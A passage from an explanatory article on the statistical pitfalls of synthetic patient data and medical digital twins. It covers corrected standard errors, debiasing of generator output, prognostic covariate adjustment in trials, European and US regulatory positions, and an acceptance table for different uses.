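With 600 real patients and 6,000 synthetic ones, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. An interval meant to extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate extends only 0.59, so a nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 45% of the time. A test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time. If the builder had weighted the registry to match the target population, the effective sample size of 333 would replace the 600 in this calculation, and the factor would rise to about 4.4.

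Multiplying the reported standard error by the factor corrects it. If age has a standard deviation of 12 years, the software reports a standard error of 0.15 years for the mean age of the 6,000 synthetic patients. The corrected standard error is 0.51 years, slightly larger than the 0.49 years from the 600 real patients. The correction depends on how many real patients the generator was trained on, so anyone who releases synthetic patients should state that number.

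### Why deep generators can do worse

The derivation assumes that the model reproduces the sample mean. Deep generators often don't, because they are trained to fit the whole distribution rather than any one mean or treatment effect. An estimate from their output can therefore differ from the real-data estimate by an amount that varies from one fit to the next. The correction leaves out this error, which may also shrink more slowly than 1/√n as the number of training patients grows.

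In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) measured how much the usual formula understates standard errors when applied to synthetic patients. They simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They drew 200 datasets at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000, trained several generators on each, and produced as many synthetic patients as there were real ones. At that ratio, the formula should understate the standard error by 29%. With the adversarial network CTGAN, it understated the standard error of mean age by 46% with 50 patients and by 79% with 5,000, so the reported precision was more misleading with more training data.

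CTGAN also removed almost the entire effect of therapy on death, even with 5,000 patients. Synthpop, a simpler method that generates one variable at a time from regressions, was off by only 3% at that size. Synthpop had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the dependencies between variables. But another simple statistical generator with the same information lost 55% of the effect because it divided age into categories.

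Decruyenaere and colleagues repeated the test on census records, treating 45,222 people as the population and drawing samples of 5,000. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value:

| Generator and quantity | Usual formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop, mean age | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Synthpop, effect of age on income | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, mean age | 12.2% | 13.2% |
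| CTGAN, effect of age on income | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For Synthpop's mean age, the usual formula gave almost exactly the 83.4% coverage that the derivation predicts for m = n, and the correction fixed this. For CTGAN's mean age, the correction barely helped, because the true standard error was about 16 times the reported one and the correction multiplies the reported one by only 1.4. This CTGAN used default settings, so a tuned one might do better, but tuning did not solve the problem in the simulations.

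Synthetic data can closely resemble the real data and still lead to wrong conclusions. All four generators in *Synthetic but Not Realistic* reproduced the individual variables, but none preserved all three of the subgroups, the effect estimates and the dependencies between variables.

### Correcting the synthetic data for one analysis

A hospital that still has the real records can remove much of this error before releasing synthetic ones. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, do this without retraining the generator. For a mean, the steps are:

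1. Generate a very large sample, such as a million patients, to find the model's own mean.
2. Subtract that mean from the mean of the real patients.
3. Add the difference to every synthetic patient's value.
4. Analyse the shifted data as usual and multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n).

If the registry's patients have a mean age of 62 and the model's mean is 64, every synthetic patient becomes two years younger. For a treatment effect, the method instead adds

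b · (A − expected A)

to each synthetic outcome. Here A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and the expected value is the model's probability of treatment for someone with the same characteristics. The number b is roughly the gap between the effect in the real data and the effect in the model.

In 250 simulations at each sample size, the shift brought the intervals for mean age close to 95% coverage for both CTGAN and the variational autoencoder TVAE. Before the shift, increasing the training data a hundredfold reduced the standard error of CTGAN's mean age by only an estimated 5%. After the shift, it fell about tenfold, as it does with real data. For the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, TVAE's intervals reached the right coverage, but CTGAN's still fell short.

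Decruyenaere and colleagues also used data from a large stroke trial, in which aspirin reduced deaths by 0.9 percentage points. They repeatedly sampled 500 patients and generated 500 synthetic ones. Seven of the first 15 intervals from unshifted data missed the true difference, even with the √(1 + m/n) correction. All 15 intervals from shifted data contained the true difference. Fifteen intervals are too few to confirm 95% coverage, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

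The method works only if whoever generates the data knows which analysis will follow, and each further analysis needs its own shift. Adding a constant to a yes-or-no variable also produces values that are neither yes nor no. Because the shift moves synthetic data towards the real records, it would leave fatigue in the registry at the recorded 25%.

Another approach keeps some real measurements in the analysis. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates a mean as

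average prediction for N patients + average of (true value − prediction) for n measured patients

Suppose a model predicts fatigue in 44% of 5,000 patients whose clinics never asked about it. Among 200 patients who were asked, it predicts 42%, but the true figure is 50%. Adding this 8-point difference to 44% gives an estimate of 52%. This corrects the model's average error, provided the 200 are a random sample of the same population.

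According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), procedures like this work only for certain kinds of estimate and mostly fill gaps in real people's records. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the idea to entirely artificial records. Combining them with real data kept the intervals valid and made them narrower in seven of eight tasks, while artificial data alone gave badly biased estimates. The generators were language models, which, unlike a generator trained only on the registry, bring in knowledge from outside the sample.

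### Whether subgroups add to routine variables

The atrial fibrillation groups of Salman and colleagues changed considerably when the model was retrained, but groups with uncertain boundaries could still help to predict death. The researchers tested this with *concordance*, which resembles the AUC but accounts for timing. Concordance is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs for which the records show who that was, and guessing would score 0.5.

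A model with age, sex, a standard stroke-risk score and three blood values had a concordance of 0.683, and adding the groups raised it to 0.733. Concordance rose more, to 0.745, when three ordinary variables were added instead: the number of hospital encounters, total days in hospital and whether the patient had ever been in intensive care. Once the model contained those variables, adding the groups raised concordance by only 0.022.

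The ordinary variables were therefore the better choice for ranking these patients, but the 0.745 is probably too high as well. The counts of encounters and hospital days include stays after the point from which the researchers measured survival. Someone who dies during the first admission cannot have a second, so a high count partly reflects survival. For patients not known to have died, follow-up also ended at their last discharge, so its length depends directly on hospital use. A fair comparison would give both models only what doctors knew at the first admission.

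### What forecasts do not establish

Shmatko and colleagues trained a copy of Delphi-2M only on synthetic histories, and it ranked real people almost as well as the original, with an average AUC of 0.74. The synthetic histories were no more similar to the training participants' histories than those of other real participants were. These results are good evidence that synthetic histories can replace real ones for training a model that ranks people by risk.

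A good score for a copy of the model trained on synthetic histories is not evidence that the patterns in those histories are medically correct. The synthetic histories would pass the original model's source effects on to the copy, such as the inflated link between one hospital diagnosis and another. These patterns would raise the copy's score because the test participants' records had the same gaps.

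Accurate forecasts do not show what a treatment would do, either. Suppose doctors give the registry's sicker patients a drug more often, but the 40 variables do not include the severity on which they base that choice. The relapses might look like this:

| Patients | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 30 of 150 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Mild disease | 1 of 50 (2%) | 14 of 350 (4%) |
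| All | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 29 of 400 (7.3%) |

If doctors chose at random which of several equally severe patients to treat, the drug prevents relapses in both groups. Treating everyone would lead to 48 relapses, compared with 76 if no one were treated. A model without data on severity would forecast a relapse risk of 15.5% with the drug and 7.3% without it. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated for patients treated as they were in the registry, but someone using them to choose a treatment would conclude that the drug doubles the risk. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating Delphi-2M's patterns as causes that doctors could act on.

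Conclusions about one person need further caution because a 20% forecast describes what happens to many people with similar records, and one person's outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. Shmatko and colleagues note that chance strongly influences the futures the model generates, and that the same history can lead to a range of outcomes. A single measurement can also be more informative than a whole history. Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as standard clinical scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a routine blood test of average sugar levels.

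### A treatment simulator for throat cancer

Yu and colleagues' digital twin uses a variational autoencoder with 16 latent dimensions to generate untreated patients. Decision trees then forecast, step by step, the radiation dose, symptoms up to a year after treatment and whether the cancer has returned by the third year. The team trained on 539 of its 676 patients and tested on the other 137.

There was much less information about relapse than the total suggests. The third-year outcome was known for only 188 patients, of whom 35 had relapsed. The test set had 36 patients with known outcomes, including six who had relapsed. The decision trees scored 0.705 on an F1 measure that averages the results for patients with and without relapse, compared with 0.455 for always predicting no relapse. On this test set, a model that found four of the six relapses and raised five false alarms would score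 0.705. Missing one more relapse would lower its score to about 0.65, so a single patient can noticeably change the result.

To keep the model manageable, Yu and colleagues used only each patient's first round of treatment and status at year three. One patient had radiotherapy, relapsed after 830 days, then had two operations, chemotherapy and more radiotherapy, and was free of disease on day 1,113. In the simplified data, this patient had radiotherapy and was free of disease at year three. A simulator trained on such records counts the success of later treatments as success of the first.

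The team then compared two extreme plans, radiotherapy alone and an aggressive combination of surgery, chemotherapy beforehand (*induction*), and radiotherapy with further chemotherapy. The simulator forecast fewer relapses and slightly more discomfort under the aggressive plan. But 75 of the 76 patients who had induction did not have surgery, so at most one patient in the data had both. The forecast for that combination therefore comes almost entirely from patients treated differently, whose doctors chose their treatments for medical reasons that the model may not account for.

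The testing of the generated patients was also limited. The team compared them with real patients one variable at a time, which cannot detect unrealistic combinations of values. They present the simulator as a foundation for later what-if studies, and the evidence does not support relying on it for more than that.

### Digital twins in clinical trials

Drug developers use the same term for a forecast of how a trial participant would do on placebo. How far to trust a conclusion drawn from the forecast depends on whether it is used to adjust a comparison between groups of real patients or to replace one of the groups.

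In *covariate adjustment*, a trial still assigns every participant at random to the drug or the control treatment. A model trained on earlier patients uses each participant's records from before the trial to calculate a *prognostic score*, the forecast outcome under the control treatment. The analysis then fits

outcome = a + b · treatment + c · score + error

where b is the estimated treatment effect. If the score has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, adjustment reduces the unexplained variance, and with it the number of patients needed, to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce a trial of 400 patients to 256.

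A poor model does little harm to the estimate because random assignment makes the scores similar in both groups on average. If every forecast is five points too high, the constant a absorbs the error. If the scores are unrelated to the outcome, c is close to zero and the trial gains nothing from using them.

A poor model can still reduce the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the planners choose 256 patients to get 80% power, expecting a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual outcomes. If the true correlation is 0.3, the power is about 65%, and they would have needed 364 patients to reach 80%. The chance of a false positive stays at 5%.

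A fair assessment of a prognostic score also compares it with ordinary adjustment. If patients' symptom scores at the start have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, adjusting for those alone reduces the number of patients required from 400 to 300. Adjusting instead for a prognostic score with a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by another 44, to 256.

Replacing control patients with a model's forecasts removes the protection of random assignment. Suppose 200 patients take a useless drug, and their symptom scores average 45 at the end of the trial. A model trained on patients from years when general care was worse forecasts an average of 50 without the drug, so the drug appears to lower scores by five points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the patients' average is about 1.1, and the false benefit would look highly statistically significant.

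Counting simulated patients as real ones makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 18 of 30 new patients with the registry's rare subtype respond to a drug, compared with 12 of the original 30, who received standard care. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about ±25, so it could be chance. If the developer generates 3,000 simulated controls from the original 30 and counts them as real, the margin shrinks to about ±18 and the difference appears statistically significant, even though no more patients have received standard care.

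### What the medicines regulators accept

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts adjustment, under stated conditions, in randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as a symptom score. It confirms that, in a large enough trial, the adjustment controls false positives and gives unbiased estimates and correct intervals even if the prognostic model performs poorly. Developers may plan smaller trials if they account for uncertainty in the model's accuracy and keep enough patients for the trial's other purposes. EMA did not approve any general procedure for building the prognostic model, and it warns that complex models may overfit. Developers should therefore measure the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in patients whose data were not used for training.

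Some European regulators remain doubtful in practice. At a meeting with industry statisticians in May 2026, statisticians from the European regulatory network said they had seen few submissions with scores of this kind, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry. They objected that the scores are hard to interpret and that each company might bring its own. They also questioned whether adjustment should reduce a trial's size at all, since safety and subgroup analyses still need patients.

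Industry representatives replied that a score used only to improve precision need not be interpretable. They are right when treatment is randomly assigned, because the treatment estimate is then valid whatever the score contains. But the regulators' concern about trial size still stands, because a score that predicts symptoms well does not help detect a rare side effect.

EMA is more cautious about control patients from outside the trial. Its *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls* calls randomised trials the gold standard but accepts that other controls can support causal conclusions in some situations. After an EMA workshop on the subject in November 2025, the agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) recommended drafting detailed advice and emphasised *exchangeability*, meaning that trial patients and external controls would have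 had similar outcomes under the same treatment. Exchangeability is harder to establish for simulated controls than for real external ones, because the model adds its own errors to any differences between the patients.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed AI in drug applications in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still described as a draft in mid-2026. In January 2026, the FDA announced ten principles, agreed with the EMA, for using AI to produce evidence about medicines (FDA, 2026). The agency also asked for comments on a pilot of AI in early-phase trials. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) points out that this request creates no legal requirements.

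Unlearn, the company that developed PROCOVA, says the FDA agrees with the EMA's opinion and considers the method consistent with current guidance. That statement concerns adjustment and does not support replacing randomised control patients with simulated ones.

### An acceptance table

The evidence a model needs depends on what someone will do with its output. The last column applies each standard to the example registry, based on the results given so far and assuming no external test has been done.

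| Use | Minimum evidence | Grounds for refusal | Example registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software or teaching | Believable records and no copies of real patients | Copies of real patients, if the data leave the hospital | Accept inside the hospitals |
| Estimating a mean or effect from synthetic patients | Analysis named in advance, number of real patients stated, corrected standard error, agreement with the real data | Unknown training size, or a variable that the hospitals recorded differently | Accept for mean age; refuse for fatigue and for the rare subtype |
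| Finding similar patients | Stable neighbours that clinicians rate above those from a raw-data search | Lists that depend on the random seed, or a raw-data search that does as well | Use the raw-data search |
| Defining subgroups | Groups that return after retraining and improve forecasts beyond routine variables | Groups that mainly separate hospitals | Use only to suggest hypotheses |
| Ranking patients by risk | Better ranking than a simple regression, and an external test with at least 100 outcomes | Poor ranking in a group that the clinic serves | Study only, without affecting care |
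| Telling a patient their risk | The evidence for ranking, plus calibration where the clinic will use it | No local outcome data | Refuse |
| Adjusting a randomised trial | Score fixed before the trial, with its correlation measured in separate patients | Score that uses information from after treatment began | Accept for a continuous outcome, without reducing the trial's size |
| Choosing a patient's treatment | Randomised evidence, or a causal analysis that measures what guided doctors' choices | Treatments that few similar patients received, or unrecorded severity | Refuse |
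| Replacing control patients | Exchangeability, an external test under current care and the regulator's prior agreement | A randomised trial is feasible, or care has changed | Refuse |

Some of these verdicts would be fairly easy to change. Following 1,000 patients at a third hospital for a year would provide about 100 relapses, enough for a first external test of the ranking and a check of calibration there. The verdict on choosing treatments would be much harder to change. In the example with unrecorded severity, giving everyone the drug reduces relapses from 12.7% to 8%. A randomised trial would need about 660 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, which in total is more than twice as many patients as the registry contains.
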